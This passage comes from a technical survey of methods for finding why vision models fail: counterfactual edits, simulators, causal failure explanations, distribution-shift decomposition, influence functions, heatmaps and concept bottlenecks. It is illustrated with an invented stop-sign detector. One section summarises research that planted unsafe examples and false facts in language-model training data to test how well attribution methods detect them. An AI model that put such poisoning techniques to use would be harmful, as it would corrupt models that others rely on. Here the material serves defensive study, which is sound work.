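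To separate the two factors, they used ImageNet's pictures to teach the generator a new "word" for each category, so that "plate" would mean the kind of plate found in ImageNet. On pictures generated with these words, accuracy was 90% for ordinary plates, 75% for plates on grass and 6% for empty plates. They then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, which confirmed that emptiness was the problem. A developer who relied on the first result would have collected pictures of plates on grass instead of empty plates.

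Image editors have improved a lot since then, but their output still needs checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the check. Its program outlines the object that should change, lines up the two pictures and counts the pixels that differ. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. The engineer would want a much lower limit on changes outside the outline, because a distant stop sign may fill 1% of a picture.

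Ding and colleagues use the edits to test the reasons that vision-language models give for their answers. If a model gives the octagonal shape as its reason for recognising a stop sign, the editor changes the shape and the program queries the model again. The answer can reasonably stay the same, because the colour and lettering may be enough, but an explanation that still cites the octagon is a fault. Across six models, a language model judged that both the answer and the explanation fitted the edited picture in only 44% to 60% of tests. Using a different judge changed one model's score by six to eight points.

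Some factors cannot naturally be changed one at a time. Fresh snow reflects light, so an edit that adds snow should also brighten the scene if the company wants to know how snowfall affects the detector, but not if it wants to know how white ground does. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) connects the image generator to an explicit causal model, which specifies what else should change along with a factor. The paper describes a trade-off between following that model faithfully and keeping the subject of the picture recognisably the same.

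Another group of methods starts from the prediction and looks for a small edit that reverses it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by switching named concepts on and off. This works well for finding suspected causes of an error in a single image, but it doesn't show how often a factor causes errors.

The best check on edited pictures is to recreate some of the changes in the real world. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images to show conditions such as different lighting or a person nearby. A vision-language model chose the best of four attempts at each edit or rejected them all. The researchers predicted the robot's success rate from how unfamiliar the edited images looked to its control network, then ran more than 500 real trials in twelve conditions. The predictions were off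 by 10 points on average for one control network and 19 for another. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do more harm than a person standing close by. In the real trials, a height change of a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while the person made almost no difference. Errors of this size are acceptable for deciding which conditions to worry about, but they are too large for detecting a difference like the 10-point gap in the stop-sign example.

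### Changing the settings of a simulator

In a simulator, the engineer can set the weather, light and position of the sign separately, and the settings determine the correct label. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events…* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator to explain failures on real photographs. Its method, SEDE, was built for networks that monitor people inside cars, for example by judging which way a driver's head is turned.

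SEDE first groups the real failures by which parts of the network contributed most to the output. For each group, a search program tries many simulator settings to generate varied pictures that the network processes similarly. The program then looks for pictures that the network gets wrong and, for each one, a nearly identical picture that the network gets right. Finally, a learning program compares the simulator settings for the wrong and right cases and writes rules such as "if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, expect an error".

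Using varied failure cases prevents irrelevant features from being mistaken for causes. Fahmy and colleagues point out that a search could otherwise get stuck on blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the network. Nearly identical cases that the network handles correctly show where the failures begin. In the unsafe regions that the rules described, the network's accuracy dropped by up to 80%.

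A rule can still combine a cause with something harmless, because the paired pictures may differ in several settings. This is easy to check in a simulator, where you can change one setting and run the network again. The bigger limitation is that the search can only find causes the simulator can represent. If it can't put snow on a sign, the rules won't include snow-covered signs.

### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

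Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) gives the classic example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, where one match is enough to start a fire. The forest still burns if either match is removed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the fire.

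Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that engineers need two kinds of explanation. They study simulated cars that crash on a track full of obstacles.

- A *sufficient explanation* is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. "Smallest" here means that no part of the set would do.
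- A *necessary explanation* is a smallest set whose removal from the full scene prevents that crash.

In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the failure, so they form a sufficient explanation. But removing obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, although those two alone would not make the car crash. Removing 6, the obstacle the car hits, would also prevent the crash, but the engineer would learn nothing from it. An engineer can generate more examples of the failure for debugging by keeping 3, 5 and 6 and varying the rest, or prevent the failure by moving 1 and 3.

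With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets, so the algorithm uses a shortcut. It removes random sets of obstacles, 50 times in the main tests, and simulates each result. Whenever a removal prevents the crash, every obstacle in the set gets a score called its *degree of responsibility*:

responsibility = 1 ÷ size of the smallest crash-preventing set that contains the obstacle

Obstacles 1 and 3 would each score 1/2. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of score until the crash disappears, and puts back any that turn out not to matter.

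Yaacov and colleagues tested this in two driving simulators. They used 15 to 19 obstacles and kept the obstacle that the car hit fixed in place. On average, the algorithm always needed fewer simulations than trying sets in order of size, but the reduction ranged from 78% (97 runs instead of 447) to 5% (324 instead of 340).

They also looked for a similar scene without the crash by moving only the obstacles in the necessary explanation. On straight roads in the more realistic simulator, with a limit of 100 simulations, this succeeded in 70% to 80% of cases. Random changes succeeded in 30% to 45%, and an earlier method called DeCaF in 15% to 35%. In the simpler simulator, random changes worked every time, but the scenes they produced were further from the original.

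Under their definition, "preventing" a crash means only that the car no longer fails in the same way. It might hit a different obstacle, so an engineer should check what happens after the change.

These definitions treat an obstacle as either present or absent. A companion paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), also considers how far an obstacle has to move to change the outcome, and assigns more responsibility to one that has to move only slightly. For the stop signs, the engineer could similarly cover 10%, 20% and 30% of each sign and record the percentage at which the detector starts to fail.

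The test on 400 pictures showed that covering a sign can produce misses. Finding out how many of the real misses in snow had that cause requires the opposite edit, removing snow from the sign. In the earlier check, the detector missed the sign in 36 snowy pictures, and 24 of those have snow on the sign. (The table above also lists 36 misses, but they are a different set.) When the editor removes the snow from those 24 signs, the detector finds 18 of them. Snow on the sign therefore explains about half of the 36 misses, though with so few pictures the true share could be between a third and two thirds.

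Covered signs explain much more of the performance gap. At the usual miss rate of 8%, the detector would have missed signs in 16 of the 200 snowy pictures anyway. The snowy pictures therefore had about 20 extra misses, and uncovering the signs removed 18 misses.

The editor had to generate the hidden lettering, and it may have produced a cleaner sign than the one under the snow. As a control, the engineer uses it to repaint part of the sign in the 12 missed pictures where the sign was uncovered. The detector then finds only one of those 12 signs, so the repainting probably didn't produce most of the 18.

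The six misses that remain after the engineer uncovers the signs may each have two sufficient causes, like the forest fire. If a sign is both half covered and in deep shadow, the engineer may have to brighten the picture as well as remove the snow. Some of the 18 misses may instead have needed both snow and poor light, and brightening those pictures would then also have fixed them. The shares explained by different causes can therefore add up to more than 100%.

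## Tracing errors to the training data

The editing test showed that covering part of a stop sign makes the detector miss it, but not why. One place to look for the reason is the training data. In the invented example, the engineer finds that only 30 of the 10,000 signs in the training set are partly covered. This shortage is the most obvious possible cause, but training data can cause errors in several ways, and each tends to leave its own pattern.

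| Problem in the training data | What the engineer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few examples of some kind | Errors on inputs that are rare in training, fewer on similar inputs that are common |
| Mislabelled examples | Wrong answers that match the labels on similar training examples |
| A spurious correlation | Errors when the accompanying feature is missing or appears with another category |
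| A change between training and use | Good results on held-out data from the original source, worse results on new data |

Some inputs are hard for any model. While developing HiBug2, Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers and divided errors into those caused by the data and those caused by difficulties in the task itself, such as hidden or very small objects and low resolution. A covered stop sign could belong to either group, because it is rare in the training set but would be harder to recognise than a clean sign even if it were common.

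### Do other models fail on the same cases?

A simple test is to run several models on the same pictures. If the task is hard, different models should fail on the same ones. Chen and colleagues did this and compared each model's worst tenth of slices, which produced the 86% overlap between object detectors mentioned earlier. The average overlap was 73% for the four models that locate people's joints, but only 31% for three image classifiers. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the detectors' failures probably come from the difficulty of the task, and that the classifiers' failures have more to do with data.

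The inference is weak because models can also share failures if they learned from similar data. The four joint-locating models were different sizes of one design, so they may well have had the same gaps in their training. The three classifiers differed in both design and training, so the low overlap between their failures doesn't show that the data caused them either.

The engineer learns more from one detector's success than from a failure shared by all of them. If a detector trained on other pictures finds most of the covered signs, the pictures of those signs contain enough information and the first detector's misses were avoidable. If every detector fails, they may all have been trained on too few covered signs. The engineer's colleague recognised the sign in every edited picture, so the task is at least possible for a person.

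### Scarcity is a clue

In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between scarcity and failure in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that generates pictures from text. They prompted it for 758 kinds of thing, first alone and then with one or two attributes, such as "a jumping dog". The model made 25 pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model checked them. A prompt counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. Stable Diffusion failed on 162 of the 758 things even without attributes.

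The researchers then used a million random training examples to estimate how common each concept was. On average, the concepts that the model drew badly were rarer. But it also failed on some fairly common ones, such as "sensor" and "badminton". In badminton images, it often distorted the racket or shuttlecock. Poor-quality data, the difficulty of the task or the design of the network could explain these failures on common concepts. The researchers also warn that adding data might not fix the failures they attribute to scarcity.

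Their rule attributes a failure to scarcity when the concept's frequency is below a chosen fraction of the average. A few very common concepts can raise the average so much that most concepts fall below it, including many that the model draws well. So the engineer could also check how well the detector handles another kind of sign that is just as rare in training. Suppose 30 training signs have graffiti, and the detector misses only 9% of such signs in testing. Then 30 examples can be enough for some kinds of sign, and rarity alone doesn't explain why the detector misses 40% of the covered ones.

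### When accuracy falls after deployment

Suppose the company starts selling cars in a snowier country, and the miss rate rises from 8.2% to 13.2%. The inputs, the relation between input and label, or both may have changed. A table with two groups is enough to show how to separate these causes.

| | Share in testing | Miss rate in testing | Share in the new country | Miss rate in the new country |
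|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sign visible | 98% | 7.5% | 88% | 9.5% |
| Sign partly covered | 2% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| All signs | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 13.2% |

The first part of the rise comes from the new mix, with the old miss rates held fixed:

Σ (new share − old share) × old miss rate = −0.10 × 7.5 + 0.10 × 40 = 3.25 points

The second part comes from the new miss rates, with the new mix held fixed:

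Σ new share × (new miss rate − old miss rate) = 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76 points

Together the two parts make up the 5-point rise. About two thirds of it comes from the larger number of covered signs. The rest comes from signs in full view, so training on covered signs is unlikely to remove it. One possible reason for this second part is that the new country's labellers also count signs seen from behind, which would change the relation between input and label. Another is that the new pictures are darker. That would be a change in the inputs, counted here only because the table has no row for dark pictures.

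The calculation also breaks down if a group is absent from the old data, because there is then no old miss rate to use. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this with an intermediate mix that favours inputs common to both datasets. Each group's share of the intermediate mix is proportional to

old share × new share ÷ (old share + new share)

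For the stop signs, this gives 96.4% whole signs and 3.6% covered ones. The rise then has three parts:

- 0.5 points from moving to the intermediate mix at the old miss rates
- 1.9 points from the changed miss rates on that mix
- 2.6 points from moving on to the new mix at the new miss rates.

If the data has no predefined groups, a classifier learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and the inputs that are hard to classify get the most weight.

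A large first part suggests giving more weight to existing training examples that resemble the new inputs. If the second part is large, the model may need newly labelled data or a feature it lacks. If the third part is large, it needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. They trained it on West Virginia data that left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so two people who look identical to the model can have different chances of employment. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

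In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the general population to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data contained too many young people, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created these problems themselves, so they knew the answers. An analyst who learned only that the relation had changed would still have to guess that education was the missing variable.

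The method can also explain why a repair failed. For a classifier of satellite images, the researchers examined a training technique that gives old and new images similar representations inside the network. As intended, the technique reduced the drop in accuracy caused by changes in the images, but it increased the drop caused by changes in the relation between images and labels, so accuracy on the new images did not improve.

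More recent methods look for the variables responsible. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) calls the two-way split only a "high-level understanding" of the cause, and estimates how much each variable contributes to each part. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that an average can hide a larger decline within a group. If a hospital model's accuracy falls from 85% to 83% overall, it may have fallen much further for some group of patients. Their method first tests whether accuracy has declined by more than a set amount in any sufficiently large group. It then tests whether changes in a few variables could account for the decline. A variable remains a possible cause unless the test rules it out, so a small dataset may leave many variables that played no part, and an expert has to check those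 that remain.

### Estimating the influence of one example

These comparisons concern whole groups, while *training data attribution* estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a prediction. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model, and see how its loss on the test case changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 training pictures would mean retraining the model 10,000 times.

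An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the standard derivation. It uses the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

1. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over *n* examples. At that point the average gradient is zero.
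2. Give one training example *z* a small extra weight ε. This adds ε∇L(z) to the average gradient, which is no longer zero, so the network's weights have to move.
3. If they move by a small amount Δ, the average gradient changes by about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the gradient changes as each weight changes. The total is zero again when HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Each example originally counts for 1/n of the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying Δ by the gradient for the test case gives the change in its loss:

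change in test loss after removing *z* ≈ (1 ÷ n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that *z* was helpful, because the test loss would rise without it. A negative result means that *z* was harmful. (Many papers calculate the effect of adding weight to *z* instead, which reverses the sign.)

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and gives θ as its answer to every question. Its loss is ½(θ − correct answer)². Nine training examples have the answer 2 and one has 12, perhaps a typing error, so training sets θ to the average, 3. For a test case with the answer 1, the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. The gradient is 3 − 1 = 2 for the test case and 3 − 12 = −9 for the outlier, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the outlier will change the test loss by (1 ÷ 10) × 2 × (−9) = −1.8. Retraining without it gives θ = 2 and a loss of 0.5, so the true change is −1.5. For removing any one of the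 other nine examples, the formula predicts a change of +0.2, and the true change is about +0.23.

Neural networks need further approximations. With a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so practical methods estimate the product with H⁻¹ without computing all of H. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, but developers often stop earlier, and H may then have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant to its diagonal, a step called damping.

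### Grouping errors by their influences

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, which groups errors that the same training examples influenced, so an engineer with 800 errors doesn't have to go through 800 separate lists of suspicious training pictures. The paper defines errors as "wrong for the same reason" when they share these influences, rather than when the pictures look alike.

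The method could list the influence of every training example on each test example and compare the lists, but with 10,000 training pictures each list would have 10,000 numbers. InfEmbed usually reduces this to 100. It approximates H⁻¹ as M D⁻¹ Mᵀ, where D is a small diagonal matrix, and gives each example the embedding

μ(z) = D^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

Multiplying two examples' embeddings number by number and adding the results gives the estimated influence of one example on the other, apart from the constant factor 1/n. Test examples with similar embeddings therefore have similar lists of influences. InfEmbed clusters them with k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In a second version, the user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and InfEmbed keeps splitting clusters until it finds slices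 that meet both limits.

If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, two errors count as similar when the network represents the inputs similarly and its outputs are wrong in the same direction. Domino also favours clusters with one kind of outcome, but its users must set the balance themselves through γ, while here the formula determines it.

In the Domino test with planted weaknesses, Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on nine combinations of data type and cause, and InfEmbed did better on eight. For rare kinds of everyday photographs, 65% of InfEmbed's ten top-ranked pictures belonged to the planted group, compared with 40% of Domino's. Domino did better only on mislabelled brain-wave recordings, with 90% against 81%. On the drawings of simple shapes, InfEmbed found 91% of the weaknesses and PlaneSpot 85%, but InfEmbed also had a higher rate of false discoveries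 (15% against 7%).

For each slice, InfEmbed also lists the *opponents*, the training examples with the most harmful total influence on it. One slice of ImageNet errors contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The opponents all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. In a set of news articles, the method found 139 science and technology stories that a classifier had nearly always classified as business. Many were about companies such as Google and Intel, so the labels may have been wrong. In another slice, the classifier called 45 business stories "world" news, perhaps because they named countries. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them by changing the data and retraining.

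They also planted a spurious correlation by adding a mark to every training X-ray from one age group. The model then failed on unmarked test X-rays from that group, and about 80% of the opponents were marked training images. But every training image from the age group had the mark, so the result can't separate the effect of the mark from the effect of the label.

Attribution is also poorly suited to finding a shortage of training examples, because it can only rank examples that exist. For the covered stop signs, the opponents might be snowy bushes that the detector learned to ignore, when the real problem is that the training set has too few covered signs.

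### Finding the harmful part of a training picture

A list of opponents doesn't show the user which feature of them caused the error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) try to find that feature. They score each training picture by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the test picture's gradient. The score is near 1 if a training step on one picture would also improve the model's output on the other, and negative if the step would make that output worse. They then calculate how much a slight change to each pixel of the training picture would change the score, and show the results as a heat map.

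When a network mistook a sheep for a dog, the two most harmful training pictures were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a scene with both a dog and a sheep. In the second picture, the map highlighted the dog.

The method is most useful when the cause of an error does not appear in the test picture. Bacha and George put a red square on the training pictures of sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common tool that highlights the important parts of a test picture, mostly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the square because the picture had none. The new method found training pictures of sheep with the square and highlighted the square.

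They also checked the maps on small photographs. They kept the 20% of a picture's pixels that the map ranked highest, blanked the rest, and trained the network on the result for one more step. Loss on the test picture fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the loss rose by 0.08. The pictures were new to the network, so this shows which pixels would help it now, not which ones shaped it during its original training.

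### How far to trust the scores

Attribution scores often disagree with the results of retraining the model. Newer methods try to match those results more closely by following the training run step by step instead of using only the final weights. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested one of these methods by leaving an example out of a single training step and repeating the rest of the run.

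They found three sources of error. The formula may not match the way the model was trained, the calculation relies on approximations, and hardware adds a little randomness. The most important mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assume a simple rule called SGD, but developers mostly train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. The table shows how well the estimated ranking of examples matched the true one, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

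| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula was better every time, but it was still poor at high learning rates, where each step changes the weights more. Errors also build up over the rest of the run, so scores are more reliable for examples seen near the end of training. All of these models are small by current standards.

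An imperfect ranking can still be useful, so Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested whether removing the top-ranked examples changes a language model's behaviour. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless ones. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it ranked most suspicious and retrained the model. LESS, an attribution method, led to the lowest rate of seriously unsafe answers in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of unsafe data, ahead of three alternatives, including a purpose-built safety classifier.

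Compared with no filtering, LESS lowered the rate in eight of the nine cases, in one from 40.7% to 22.7%. In the ninth, the rate rose from 38.7% to 42.0%. In four cases, the filtered model was safer than one that had never seen the unsafe examples, so chance differences between training runs may be large. The comparison did not include retraining after removing 30 random examples, which would have helped show how large these differences are.

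Jiao and colleagues also taught models false facts, then removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each fact and retrained the models. They tested the retrained models on questions that the originals had always answered with the false fact. The largest model still gave the false answer to 1% of these questions after filtering by gradient cosine similarity, the kind of score that Bacha and George use, compared with 23% after filtering with LESS and 27% with a plain keyword search. No method was best at everything, and simple alternatives sometimes did better.

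Attribution can also confuse style with content. When the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, the methods flagged many of the refusals as unsafe. For the largest model, LESS's detection score fell from 0.63 to 0.37, while the safety classifier's barely changed (0.83 to 0.82).

An engineer who suspects particular training pictures should therefore retrain without them and compare the result with several retrainings that each leave out the same number of randomly chosen pictures. With only 30 covered signs in the training set, removing some would mostly show whether the detector learned anything from them. To test whether the shortage of covered signs causes the errors, the engineer would need to add more.

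## Tracing errors to what the network computes

An engineer may find that covering part of a stop sign makes a detector miss it, and that the training set contains few covered signs. The engineer still doesn't know which feature the detector loses when snow hides part of a sign. It could be the lettering, the red colour or the octagonal outline, and the answer affects which pictures to collect. A caption from another model describes only the picture, so the engineer has to examine what the detector computes to learn whether it uses a feature.

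### What a heatmap measures

The most common tool is the heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested 15 ways of calculating one. The simplest uses the gradient, which here is how fast a category's score changes as a pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the picture with random noise added.

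A gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score equals a pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the pixel's value is 3, a slight change has no effect and the gradient is zero, although the pixel is the whole reason for the score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by moving gradually from a blank baseline to the real picture:

contribution of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × its average gradient along the way

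With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path to the input and 0 for the rest, so the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full score.

Other methods send the score backwards through the network and divide it among the units of each layer. Adebayo and colleagues reset the top layers of a trained network to random values, which ruins its predictions, but the maps from some of these methods, such as Guided Backprop, hardly changed. Such maps can't explain a mistake that the top layers made.

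Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the network responded. A bright patch on the face of a stop sign could mean that the network responded to the colour, the lettering or both.

### Whether heatmaps reveal a fault

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps expose a spurious correlation by training a small network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the heatmaps reflected this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a map of the background alone, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

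Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared heatmaps of the same picture from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. The two maps were very similar, with scores from 0.73 to 0.99 depending on the method.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they didn't firmly reject the model. Their median rating was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. They did reject models with wrong labels or randomised layers, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

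A background that fills most of the picture is easy to spot. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder test, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures for one category. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that category, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

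When a picture contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it for both flawed and sound models. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched a map of the tag alone with a score of 0.71 for the flawed model and 0.76 for the sound one. Researchers therefore could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the model used it. When a picture had no tag, there was nothing to highlight. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

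They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur, and it could not detect concepts the user had not defined.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

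| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three kinds of explanation made people doubt the flawed model more, but only those who had both TCAV scores and a warning rejected it. Even that group rated the sound model just one point higher than the flawed one.

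*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. A high score would show that an explanation contains the relevant information, but people might still fail to notice it, as many did in the two user studies.

Finding a bug in practice usually takes more than one kind of explanation. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) worked with practitioners to find out which explanations help at which step. The practitioners combined visual and textual explanations in no standard order, and moved between running queries and browsing. Balayn and colleagues conclude that tools should offer several kinds of explanation and guide people through them.

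The stop-sign engineer has an advantage over the people who had no warning, because earlier tests already pointed to covered signs. In the invented example, the heatmaps of detected signs are brightest on the white letters. But letters have strong contrast, so they might stand out even in the heatmaps of a detector that ignores them. The engineer therefore treats the heatmaps only as a reason to test the lettering.

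### Grouping errors by what the network used

HUDD, a method from researchers at the University of Luxembourg, clusters errors by heatmaps of the network's internal units, so people don't have to compare 800 heatmaps by eye. Like SEDE, the simulator method described earlier, it groups errors to which the same units contributed, even if the pictures look different.

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a company that bought its network may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, therefore proposed SAFE, which doesn't use the tested network's internals. SAFE passes the misclassified pictures through VGG-16, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and reduces each picture to 256 numbers. It then clusters the pictures with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and so can find clusters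 of any shape. For a network that tracks where a driver is looking, SAFE took 3 minutes to extract the features, while HUDD took 65 minutes to calculate its heatmaps.

Attaoui and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pictures with known settings, such as the angle of the head. They called a cluster explanatory if its pictures had very similar values for some setting and the average was near a value likely to cause errors, such as the boundary between two gaze directions. For a network that judges whether a driver's eyes are open, all of SAFE's clusters were explanatory in a typical run, compared with 57% of HUDD's. For two other networks, the methods did about equally well. SAFE made more and smaller clusters for the eye pictures, which makes similar values within a cluster more likely.

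SAFE gives up the main advantage of heatmaps, which is that they reflect the tested network's own computation. Its clusters show only which failed images have similar VGG-16 features. If SAFE still does at least as well as the heatmap method, the tested network's computation added little to the grouping. Both methods also cluster errors without including successes, so someone still has to test the causes that their "root cause clusters" suggest.

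SAFE's developers also measured how many pictures a person needs to see. They gave 19 PhD students clusters represented by 5, 10 or 15 pictures and a checklist of possible common features. The students' answers were 89% correct with 5 pictures, 84% with 10 and 74% with 15. The differences were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that more pictures helped. The researchers suggest that larger sets contain more odd pictures, which can mislead someone looking for a shared feature. Choosing from a checklist is easier than writing a description from scratch, which the students in Johnson and colleagues' study had to do.

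The clusters can reveal a fault that no retraining would fix. For example, some of the pictures that the gaze network misclassified showed eyes looking straight ahead, and the network had no category for that direction. For other errors, both methods pick new pictures that resemble those in the clusters, people label them, and the network is retrained with them included. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from adding randomly chosen pictures.

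| Task | Before | Random pictures | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Head position | 44.1% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Position of facial features | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Wearing glasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

SAFE came first every time, but on the last four tasks random pictures alone produced an improvement more than 80% as large. SAFE's lead may also be overstated, because Attaoui and colleagues chose the new pictures for their resemblance to errors in the test set, then measured accuracy on the same test set.

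### Borrowing features from another network

Barlow, the tool that found the weakness with purses, describes errors using features from a *robust* network, which is trained to keep its answer under the worst possible small change to a picture. People find the features of such networks easier to interpret than those of ordinary ones.

Barlow selects the 20 features most informative about whether the tested model fails on a category, then fits a decision tree at most three questions deep. In their evaluation, Singla and colleagues looked for branches that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the category's average and contained more than 20% of its errors. To show what a feature means, Barlow displays the six pictures that activate it most, heatmaps of those pictures, and copies altered to strengthen the feature.

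One feature responded to dog collars. When a standard classifier answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall and 31.8% of the time for pictures with little sign of a collar. Many ridgebacks in the training pictures presumably wore collars.

Crowd workers described 1,200 of these displays. For more than 800, their average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then each used Barlow for an hour on two groups of pictures. Ten could describe the features in both groups and four in only one, partly because some features mixed unrelated things such as sky and wires. One participant noticed that the model seemed to rely on hair to recognise seat belts. Participants most often proposed collecting more data, but the study did not test any of their proposals.

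Barlow finds only correlations, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Also, when the tested model is not the robust one, as with the purses, the features are properties of the pictures, and the tested model may not represent buckles at all. In the practitioner study, the tested model was the robust one, so the features did belong to it.

### Networks that name their concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is built so that people can check which concepts it used. Its first part estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as "black bill" or "forest", is present in a picture. Its second part predicts the category from these probabilities alone. A person can change a concept's probability by hand and rerun the second part to see exactly how the prediction changes.

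*CB-SLICE* uses this to find error slices. It starts with the misclassified pictures in a validation set and calculates how much each concept matters to the prediction:

T = (1 − c) · D(prediction with the concept absent ‖ original prediction) + c · D(prediction with the concept present ‖ original prediction)
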